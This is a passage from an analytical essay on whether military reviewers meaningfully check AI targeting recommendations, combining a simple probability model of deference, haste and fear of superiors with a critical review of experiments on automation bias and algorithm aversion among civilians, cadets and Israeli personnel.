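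Johnson argues that these systems are active participants in a decision and shouldn't be treated as passive tools. He proposes remedies including mandatory override mechanisms, trust-calibration systems and context-specific training. His article is a work of ethics, so it gives reasons to worry about deference in crises but doesn't measure how common it is. An override mechanism would help an official who otherwise has no way to stop a process, but it would do less for one who is afraid to use it in front of the chief of staff.

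Fear of superiors can't explain every case, however. The American president, who has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, has no superior. Erskine and Miller still think that leaders who are formally in the loop could end up "merely endorsing" outputs they can neither understand nor effectively audit. By the time a recommendation reaches a president, several agencies may have built their own advice on it. Refusing it then means setting aside the work of hundreds of people because of a personal doubt. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their broader forecast, that AI will increasingly inform decisions to go to war, is speculative.

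Erskine and Miller also point out that a large government may have more than one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which guard their roles jealously and may each use their own AI, so a president could receive competing assessments in the middle of a crisis. They expect this to make deference and opacity worse, and it might, if each agency defends its own system. But disagreement can also be useful, because the president then knows that at least one of the systems is wrong. The president loses that warning if officials blend the assessments into one agreed recommendation first.

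Deference may also change an institution over time. Erskine and Miller summarise an argument by Erskine and Davis that decision-support systems will reduce a state's capacity to learn as they become embedded in it. Erskine and Davis expect such a state to respond less to outside criticism and to be less likely to follow international limits on the use of force. This prediction about whole governments would be hard to test. A similar effect is easy to imagine on a smaller scale, in a headquarters where nobody has refused a recommendation for a year. New staff there would have no example of a refusal to learn from and would not know what happens to someone who refuses.

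### When military organisation makes refusal easier

Military discipline can also protect a reviewer who says no, because soldiers have to follow rules as well as superiors. If the rules require two independent sources before a strike, a lieutenant with only one can refuse by citing the rule, which takes less courage than disputing a colonel's judgment. The law of war supports such refusals, since the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one.

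The Protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. A lawyer can often object more easily than a junior staff officer because objecting is part of the job, and more easily still if another lawyer writes the performance report. But lawyers rely on the file they are given, so they may give sound advice based on wrong facts if the software left the neighbours out of its assessment and nobody has looked for them.

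Several layers of approval can catch more mistakes than one if each reviewer judges independently. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each catch half of all wrong recommendations. If they judge independently, one wrong recommendation in eight gets past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). If the lawyer and the commander trust the analyst instead, half of the wrong recommendations get through, and the log still shows three approvals. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* argues more generally that reliable collective judgement depends on how institutions organise independence and correction, as well as on each person's competence.

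Independent reviewers also block good recommendations, which helps explain why organisations let their independence erode. If each of the three reviewers wrongly refuses 10% of good recommendations, together they block about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). A commander who loses more than a quarter of the valid targets will be tempted to tell the later reviewers to stop second-guessing the earlier ones. That would bring the loss down towards 10%, but it would also let four times as many wrong recommendations through. The commander would notice the recovered targets long before the additional errors.

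More procedure doesn't necessarily improve review. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the institutional side of military automation, predicts that armed forces that adopt AI will also adopt more institutionalised processes, because automated systems need orderly conditions to work. It warns that this could unintentionally create unmanageable administrative complexity. A reviewer with many forms to complete may well assume that someone checked the target at another step.

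Soldiers have often been unimpressed by new technology. The same article quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who recalled that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to modify software, and that computer trucks used in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. People who have to repair a system in the field know its faults and are unlikely to assume it is always right. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* says this kind of repair from below is still a fundamental feature of military information practice. Such repair is much harder with a large neural network, because nobody can quickly correct its behaviour with a few lines of code. Armed forces may therefore be losing a useful source of scepticism.

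Parnas's resignation also shows that people inside military programmes do refuse. In the 1980s he sat on a computing panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. He concluded that nobody could make its software trustworthy without realistic tests, which were impossible before an actual war, so he resigned and published his objections. But he was an eminent outside expert with a career elsewhere, and he had months to decide whether to reject a whole programme. Objecting is harder for a captain on a night shift, who has to challenge a single recommendation while the next one waits, and then return to the same job the next day.

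Vold, in the collection that Erskine and Miller introduce, argues that decision-support systems could improve commanders' judgement by narrowing and ranking their options and by offsetting fatigue. A commander who isn't exhausted may be more willing to argue with a recommendation. The benefit depends on which options the software removes, because commanders can't argue for options they never see.

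Distrust of new tools protects people only if reviewers act on it. An officer may complain about a system off duty and still approve everything it recommends on shift, because refusing is riskier for the officer than complaining. A survey would count this officer as a sceptic. To find out whether scepticism improves review, researchers have to observe what officers do with recommendations they believe are wrong, preferably while a superior is waiting for the answer.

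## How the three pressures combine in one decision

An officer who believes a recommendation is wrong may still be right to accept it. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the officer, the officer will be wrong in most of their disagreements. A simple model with invented numbers shows when the officer should accept, and how opacity, haste and fear of superiors change the answer.

### When a sensible reviewer accepts everything

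Suppose software identifies 1,000 objects as military targets, and a reviewer checks each one and forms her own view. The software is right with probability a, and her check is right with probability h. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to misjudge an object when the software has misjudged it. For now, assume that striking the wrong object is as bad as missing a real target.

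The software is right and the reviewer wrong with probability a(1 − h). The reverse happens with probability (1 − a)h. When they disagree, the software is therefore right with probability

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

This is more than one half whenever a is greater than h, so refusing makes sense only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software.

If the software is right in 900 of 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer judges 80% of them correctly, whether they are right or wrong, she doubts 80 of the software's 100 errors but also 180 of its correct recommendations. The software is right in 180 of these 260 disagreements, or 69%. If she refused every recommendation she doubted, there would be 200 wrong decisions instead of 100, because she would reject 180 correct recommendations and miss 20 errors. A sensible reviewer who can't tell which of her doubts are right will therefore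 accept every recommendation, including all 100 errors.

Removing this reviewer would not change any decision. Douer and Meyer (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, using a more elaborate model that measures how much of an outcome depends on the human. Applying it to autonomous weapons, they find that the human share is often low, even when the human performs major functions. The model assumes that conditions stay stable and that everyone knows how reliable the human and the machine are, but these assumptions rarely hold in war.

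### What a warning about doubtful cases changes

The reviewer accepts everything because all 260 disagreements look alike to her. Suppose the software becomes less opaque and marks 200 of the 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and 80 of those 200 are wrong. The software is right in only 60% of the doubtful cases, so her own check, which is right 80% of the time, is more accurate. If she follows her own check in those cases and accepts the other 800 recommendations, she stops 64 errors and wrongly refuses 24 real targets. The total falls from 100 errors to 60.

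This works only if the warnings mark the recommendations that are more likely to be wrong. If the software marked 200 recommendations at random, about 20 of them would be wrong, and she should still accept them all. An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this. Each of its AI advisers was right 66% of the time, but some expressed confidence that better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants with those advisers were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided answers.

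### How haste and personal cost cancel the gain

When recommendations arrive faster than the reviewer can check them properly, h falls. If it falls to 0.55, the software is again more accurate than she is in the doubtful cases. She would make 90 errors in those 200 cases if she followed her own check, compared with 80 if she accepted every recommendation.

Now suppose she has enough time, so that h is 0.8 again, but her superiors are harder on wrong refusals than on wrong approvals. If a wrong refusal costs her personally C times as much as a wrong acceptance, refusing is in her interest only when

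(1 − a)h > C × a(1 − h)

In the doubtful cases, a is 0.6. If C is 3, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.36, so she accepts. Refusing would be worth the risk to her only if she were right more than about 82% of the time.

| Reviewer's situation, with warnings | Errors if she accepts everything | Errors if she follows her own check in doubtful cases | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, equal costs | 100 | 60 | Follows her own check |
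| Haste, equal costs | 100 | 110 | Accepts |
| Enough time, wrong refusals cost her three times as much | 100 | 60 | Accepts |

In this example, either haste or the threat of punishment for a wrong refusal is enough to bring the total back to 100. An army that adds warnings gains nothing if it keeps the same pace, or if it slows the pace but still punishes wrong refusals.

The personal penalty in the model is based on McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, people face an extra penalty, such as an audit, for mistakes they make against a recommendation, so they follow it even when they have good private information against it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that software should sometimes give no recommendation when it is unsure, because people then have nothing to deviate from.

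Some evidence from real jobs fits this account. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

Tennis officials also seem to have shifted towards the less troublesome mistake after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge calls using the Hawk-Eye camera system. A mistaken "out" call is awkward to reverse because it has already stopped the rally, and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, found that when the ball landed within 20 millimetres of the line, officials wrongly called fewer balls "out" and more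 balls "in" than before. Their overall accuracy did not detectably fall, so a headquarters that tracked only accuracy could miss a similar shift among its own reviewers.

### Telling bias from reasonable deference

The hurried reviewer with an h of 0.55 is right to accept everything, because her own checks would add errors. A reviewer with enough time and no fear of punishment is biased if she accepts doubtful cases because she overestimates the software. The reviewer who fears her colonel may not be biased. A log would show the same approvals for all three reviewers.

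To tell the three pressures apart, an investigator needs to know how accurate each reviewer's own check was, what she believed about the software and what consequences she would have faced for a mistake. Outcomes alone can mislead. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. It associates automation bias with cases in which the person was right at first but then followed the AI's wrong advice.

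Under Campagner and colleagues' test, automation bias is absent if people who were right at first reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. The sensible reviewer in the first example fails this test because she accepts wrong advice 80 times and never rejects it, yet no other rule available to her would have produced fewer errors. Campagner and colleagues also show that passing such tests is different from improving on the AI's accuracy.

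### When the reviewer and the software share faulty data

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If an old map shows a school as a barracks, the software may use the map and the reviewer may consult it to check the software. Suppose shared sources like this explain 40 of the 80 wrong recommendations in the doubtful group, and she misjudges all 40. If she follows her own check in the doubtful cases, total errors fall from 100 to 92 rather than to 60.

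Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often both are wrong:

(1 − a)(1 − h) + ρ√[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 from a large study of human and AI judgements. At that correlation, with a still at 0.9 and h at 0.8, the reviewer would doubt only about 31 of the software's 100 errors instead of 80.

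Agreement between the analyst and the software also becomes less reassuring. About 3% of the recommendations that both judge correct are wrong if their errors are independent, compared with about 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.41. A commander who sees them agree may think that two sources have confirmed the target, although both relied on the same map.

People often make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats AI advice as independent when it partly repeats what the person already knows. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes this person's decisions worse, even though its advice contains useful information. When the overlap is large, either the person or the AI should decide alone, depending on how good the AI is.

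A confidence score on the screen doesn't solve the problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers people and machines whose stated probabilities are accurate on average. It proves that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will sometimes do worse than either the person or the machine alone, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Such a rule can override that one only when the other is completely certain. To do better, a headquarters needs records of whether the person or the machine was right when they disagreed, and in war it may never get them.

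The exception matters for military review because a reviewer's certainty varies. A captain who is right 80% of the time overall may be practically certain when she sees children in the yard. She should refuse that strike even if the software is usually more accurate than she is. The simple model leaves out such cases because it gives her the same accuracy in every decision.

### When a wrongful killing counts for more than a missed target

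So far, the model gives both kinds of error equal weight. In the first example, if the reviewer accepts everything, she allows 100 wrongful strikes and misses no real targets. If she refuses whenever she has doubts, she allows 20 wrongful strikes and misses 180 real targets. Her refusals double the total number of errors but prevent 80 wrongful strikes.

Refusing is therefore the better policy if one wrongful strike is worse than 2.25 missed targets (180 divided by 80). Many people would consider a wrongful strike on a family's house far worse than that. If errors are correlated at 0.41, the threshold rises to about 4.2 missed targets, because more of her doubts are then mistaken.

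Haste is also a weaker reason to accept the AI's recommendation if a wrongful strike is worse than a missed target. In the doubtful cases, the hurried reviewer who follows her own check stops 44 wrongful strikes and misses 54 targets. If a wrongful strike is at least 1.25 times as bad as a missed target, she should refuse when in doubt.

An army could sincerely hold that view and still get the opposite behaviour from its reviewers. If it considers a wrongful strike five times as bad as a missed target, but a reviewer's superiors penalise her three times as heavily for a wrong refusal as for a wrong acceptance, she will accept doubtful recommendations that the army would want her to refuse.

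Wrongly rejecting a recommendation can also do more harm than wrongly accepting it. In missile defence, the reviewer may be right to approve an interception she thinks is probably unnecessary. When there is time for more surveillance, she may not have to choose between the two errors.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers outside the armed forces have tested many human–AI teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The team did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, and better than the people by 0.46 when the people were better alone.

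The simple model predicts that a reviewer adds nothing to a more accurate system, but in these results reviewers lowered accuracy. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and the two together with 69%. Accepting every AI answer would have given 73%, so people must have overruled the AI in some cases where it was right.

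The same researchers also ran a test with bird photographs, in which people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A reviewer equally reliable on every photograph could not have raised the score that much. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

The average loss may depend on which studies are counted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the same three researchers found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review of generative AI. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the review's 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the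 AI alone. AI agents also found the studies and extracted the numbers, and humans made only small checks of that work.

Experts sometimes defer too little. In one of seven medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists examined knee scans and then saw advice from a simulated AI. They kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements and were wrong in 238 of those 440, so they would have done better to accept the advice. In another dataset, endoscopists kept their answer in 1,205 disagreements and were right in 954 of them. They were more accurate than their AI before seeing its advice, and its help made them more accurate still.

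Bail judges resemble the radiologists more than the endoscopists. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An army with similar reviewers could reduce its errors by forbidding overrides, but that would also stop the few reviewers whose overrides are good.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested something close to having the model flag doubtful cases. They used an AI to check 1,918 sentences for factual errors. It was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time in the 280 cases where its confidence was lowest. People working without its help were right in 71.3% of those cases. Using the human answers for those cases and the AI's answers for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This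 removed about 13% of the AI's errors, compared with 40% in the invented example.

These people hadn't seen the AI's verdict, whereas a military reviewer usually has. In further tests on the doubtful cases, people who saw the verdict and a confidence score did worse than people without help when the AI was wrong, but people who saw only the evidence the AI had found did not. With that evidence, human answers raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But when the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and a full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

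Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The AI was right 65.3% of the time, and always choosing correctly between its answer and the human one would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the methods they tried for choosing did slightly worse on average than relying only on the more accurate of the two.

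In the same study, groups of three people working without AI were right 62.5% of the time overall but only 36.7% of the time on questions that the AI got wrong. If the groups' errors had been independent of the AI's, the two figures would have been about the same. People who saw three possible answers from the AI, with reasons for each, were right 20.6% of the time on the questions that the AI got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop.

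Combining separate answers from people and machines can work well when they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone. A military headquarters could apply this by asking an analyst to identify an object before seeing the software's label. The analyst would need time to do this and a commander willing to accept the answer.

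## Experiments on whether soldiers follow or resist machine advice

Researchers can measure how far people rely on advice by first asking them to answer without it, as in the face-matching experiment. Participants then receive advice, which the researchers have made right in some rounds and wrong in others, and decide again. The researchers can then count how often participants follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

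| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant switches to the advice | Good use of advice | Automation bias |
| Participant keeps the first answer | Algorithm aversion | Good refusal |

The table applies only when the advice contradicts the first answer. A participant who already agrees has nothing to accept or refuse.

People's skill affects how many chances they get to make each error. Suppose there are 100 rounds with two possible answers, and half the advice is wrong. If a participant's first answer is right 80% of the time, wrong advice will contradict a right answer in about 40 rounds, and right advice will contradict a wrong answer in about 10. For a participant who guesses, the figures are about 25 and 25. A skilled group could therefore show more automation bias than an unskilled one simply because more of its first answers were right.

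The labels in the table are also a little harsh, since deferring to an adviser that seems more accurate can be reasonable. In several of these experiments, participants didn't know that about half the advice was wrong.

Other experiments don't ask participants for their own answer before showing them advice. They show one group a machine's recommendation and another group a human's, and compare how often each group accepts it. Researchers can then tell whether people treat machine advice differently from human advice, but they can't tell which group decides better unless they also know which recommendations are right.

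### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to distinguish their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most test rounds, a team member then offered an identification. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

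Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on people's knowledge of AI and experience with it. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge become overconfident.

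The curve fits their theory, but it shows how often people switched answers, not how often they were wrong, so a switch from wrong to right counts the same as one from right to wrong. Three quarters of participants also scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so the fall at the high end of the scale depends on relatively few people.

People switched their answers most often for a human if the adviser had been through extensive testing, but more often for an AI if the adviser was still in testing. They also switched about 3 percentage points more in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so deadline experiments on civilians isolate the effect of time better.

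The average participant got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who perform that poorly have little reason to stick with their first answer, particularly when an adviser with extensive training disagrees. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was still a fair stand-in for the low-level personnel who identify aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

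The error counts cover only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the answer against a guide to the wings and tail. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The raw figures, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, were 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public.

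This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group. If they were also more accurate in the test rounds, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer more often for them than for the public, yet they still switched less often. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young public hardly distinguished between the two. It is sensible for a reviewer to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, although the one in this experiment was no more accurate.

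Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public, but their evidence on algorithm aversion is much weaker. They report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and they infer that military education doesn't reduce this error. But the cadets' percentage is 229 rejections out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser. If the advice was right in half of those, about 258, then the cadets' first answers in these rounds must have been wrong at least 89% of the time. This is very unlikely for people who got 77% right in practice. The 229 rejections probably include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

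Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. If it also counts agreement as rejection, the similar percentages are poor evidence that the two groups resisted good advice equally. The study would then establish the cadets' calibration for only one of the two errors, accepting bad advice. This matters because the cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the young public leaned the other way. A sceptical group will usually accept less bad advice, but it may also refuse more good advice.

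The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps, but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so a course on how AI works may not have protected the cadets.

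### Students who followed a random robot

An earlier result looks far worse for human review. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 American students and then with 423 adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

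The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with the students, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The online participants reversed 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than guessing.

The robot's appearance mattered less than Holbrook and colleagues had expected. The students deferred to a projected image about as often as to a life-sized machine in the room. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

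Participants deferred selectively. Those who kept their answer had started out more confident (about 66 on a 100-point scale) than those who changed it (about 49). Participants were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people in real situations may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back.

The task made deference unusually likely because participants couldn't look at the symbol again and had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they recommend testing soldiers, police officers and medical staff.

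### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky did test soldiers, and found the opposite error, in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They built a close replica of a real decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using information about the target that came either from the system or from human intelligence officers. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limits and doubts about accountability.

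Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers rather than a machine, especially when they expected high collateral harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. He uses this to criticise legal and ethical scholars who repeat the claim, without experimental evidence, that commanders will rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, but he warns that this is one study with clear limitations. His summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and a gap of 2 percentage points would have very different consequences from one of 30.

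The result shows that these participants trusted the machine less than they trusted the human officers, but not that they trusted it too little. Suppose that only 60% of a set of strikes were justified, and that participants approved 90% of them when a human officer recommended them and 75% when the software did. They would have trusted the software less than the officer while still approving too many strikes from both. To call the participants' behaviour algorithm aversion in the strict sense, the researchers would need to know how reliable each source was.

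A commander may also have good reasons to treat advice from a machine differently from advice from an intelligence officer. The officer can answer questions and may lose their career over a careless report. When a strike might kill many civilians, the law of war can require a commander to refuse to order it on the basis of an unexplained recommendation.

### What explanations changed

The second Israeli experiment gave participants more information about each recommendation. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), which reprints the study's abstract, describes strike scenarios that came with three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky reports that the extra detail eliminated the gap between human and machine recommendations. According to the abstract, the explanation features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's advice.

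However, the main outcome was approval, which can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are sound and 20 are faulty. Reviewers approve half of each group without explanations, or 50 in total, and 70 in total with explanations. That increase doesn't show whether they became better at telling sound recommendations from faulty ones.

| | Sound strikes approved, out of 80 | Faulty strikes approved, out of 20 | Total approved |
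|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanation improves judgement | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Explanation only increases acceptance | 56 | 14 | 70 |

A researcher who counted only approvals would see the same reduction in aversion in the last two rows. In one row, reviewers use the explanation to find 16 of the 20 faulty recommendations. In the other, the explanation reassures them, and they approve 4 more faulty strikes than before.

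To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to plant faults that a careful reader could find in the source data, such as a phone intercept from a month before the suspect moved in. Explanations would improve judgement if they raised approvals of sound recommendations and lowered approvals of faulty ones. The study shows that explanations can change how willing military users are to accept a machine's advice, but it doesn't yet give an armed force reason to expect fewer wrongful strikes.

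Kahn and colleagues cite a review of civilian research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. Three pieces of source data might help a reviewer do this if the reviewer can check them against something else. If all three come from the software's own database and the reviewer can't examine the underlying sources, they may only make the recommendation more persuasive.

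Approval also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. According to the same comment under Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A reviewer who wants a target hit may welcome an explanation as justification for a decision already made.

### Trainee officers who ignored labels or changed their minds

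In Australia, 81 trainee officers showed neither automation bias nor a benefit from AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) had them act as a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached or passed a friendly soldier. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

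Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, though accurate labels had plenty of room to help. Read as a standard logit model, the results for the clearer version of one set of clips imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. They apparently shot many people who posed no threat.

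Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so some may have decided to ignore them altogether. People may also trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool, even if they believe the tool is probably accurate. The study, with 81 participants, could also have missed a moderate effect. But if the warning did lead trainees to ignore the labels, it protected them from wrong labels while also preventing them from benefiting from correct ones.

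Nearly all these studies give people a few minutes with a new adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant for three months in a command-and-control exercise. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both gave the same help with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

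The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After they chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. About half changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more people would die in total, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

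Three months of working together didn't make the cadets noticeably warier of a robot than of a person. The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind wasn't an error. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking. Tossell and colleagues also didn't test the cadets at the start of the three months, so their study can't show whether familiarity increased the influence of the advice.

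### Why the results differ

| Study | Who took part | Advice | Time, opacity or institutional pressure varied? | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Aircraft identification from an AI or a human analyst | Time, but together with picture difficulty | Not separated; the study counts all switching |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public | The same | The same, but the error counts use only the easier rounds | Automation bias, less often among cadets; the aversion figures are doubtful |
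| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online adults | Random opinions from a robot | None | Strong automation bias |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Target information from software or human officers | Opacity, through added explanation | Algorithm aversion, by comparison with human officers |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Right, wrong or no labels on video | None | No detectable effect of the labels |
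| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Moral advice from a robot or a person | None | Neither error measurable |

The participants' profession can't fully explain why the civilians in the table seem to defer to machine advice and the soldiers don't. The West Point study, which gave both groups the same task, found that civilians deferred more, but this was a difference of degree. The other studies differ from one another in too many ways for their results to be attributed to profession alone.

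The evidence available to people probably matters at least as much. The Australian trainees, who could watch the stranger's hands, disregarded the labels, while Holbrook's participants, who had to rely on memory, deferred to the robot in most disagreements. The least confident of Holbrook's participants deferred most, and in the nine-country study people switched their answers more when part of the aircraft was hidden. A reviewer who can look at the target is therefore likely to judge more independently than one who sees only a score.

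The Israeli result complicates this, because a lack of detail there went with less acceptance. The difference may come from the choices participants faced. The Israeli participants could refuse a doubtful strike and leave things as they were, but Holbrook's participants had no safe option, because the instructions said that sparing an enemy would also get civilians killed. An opaque recommendation may lead people to refuse when refusing seems safe, and to follow the machine when every option seems dangerous. No experiment has tested this directly, but if it is right, an air-defence crew facing a possible missile will behave more like Holbrook's students than like the Israeli participants.

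These results seriously undermine any claim that people simply defer to machines. In the best-matched test, cadets followed wrong advice in fewer than one round in ten, and in the largest military sample, people were more suspicious of software than of their colleagues. Anyone who predicts that review will be nominal in a particular headquarters needs to identify what would make it so there, such as the pace, the display or the consequences of refusing.

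Commanders who are averse to machine advice may still approve more strikes, because software can recommend far more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders approved 80% of the human nominations and only 40% of the machine's, strikes would rise from 80 a year to 7,300. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue on theoretical grounds that this capacity threatens restraint in war even if every target is lawful, since armies have often spared lawful targets only because they couldn't attack them all.

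### What a short survey can miss

The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, whereas a targeting officer may review recommendations for 12 hours. Someone who checks ten aircraft carefully may be less careful by the four-hundredth. The cadets also had nothing to lose by refusing advice, and none of these experiments, as described, had a senior officer present who wanted the strike. The accountability experiments on pilots and students suggest that what people expect to answer for can change how carefully they check.

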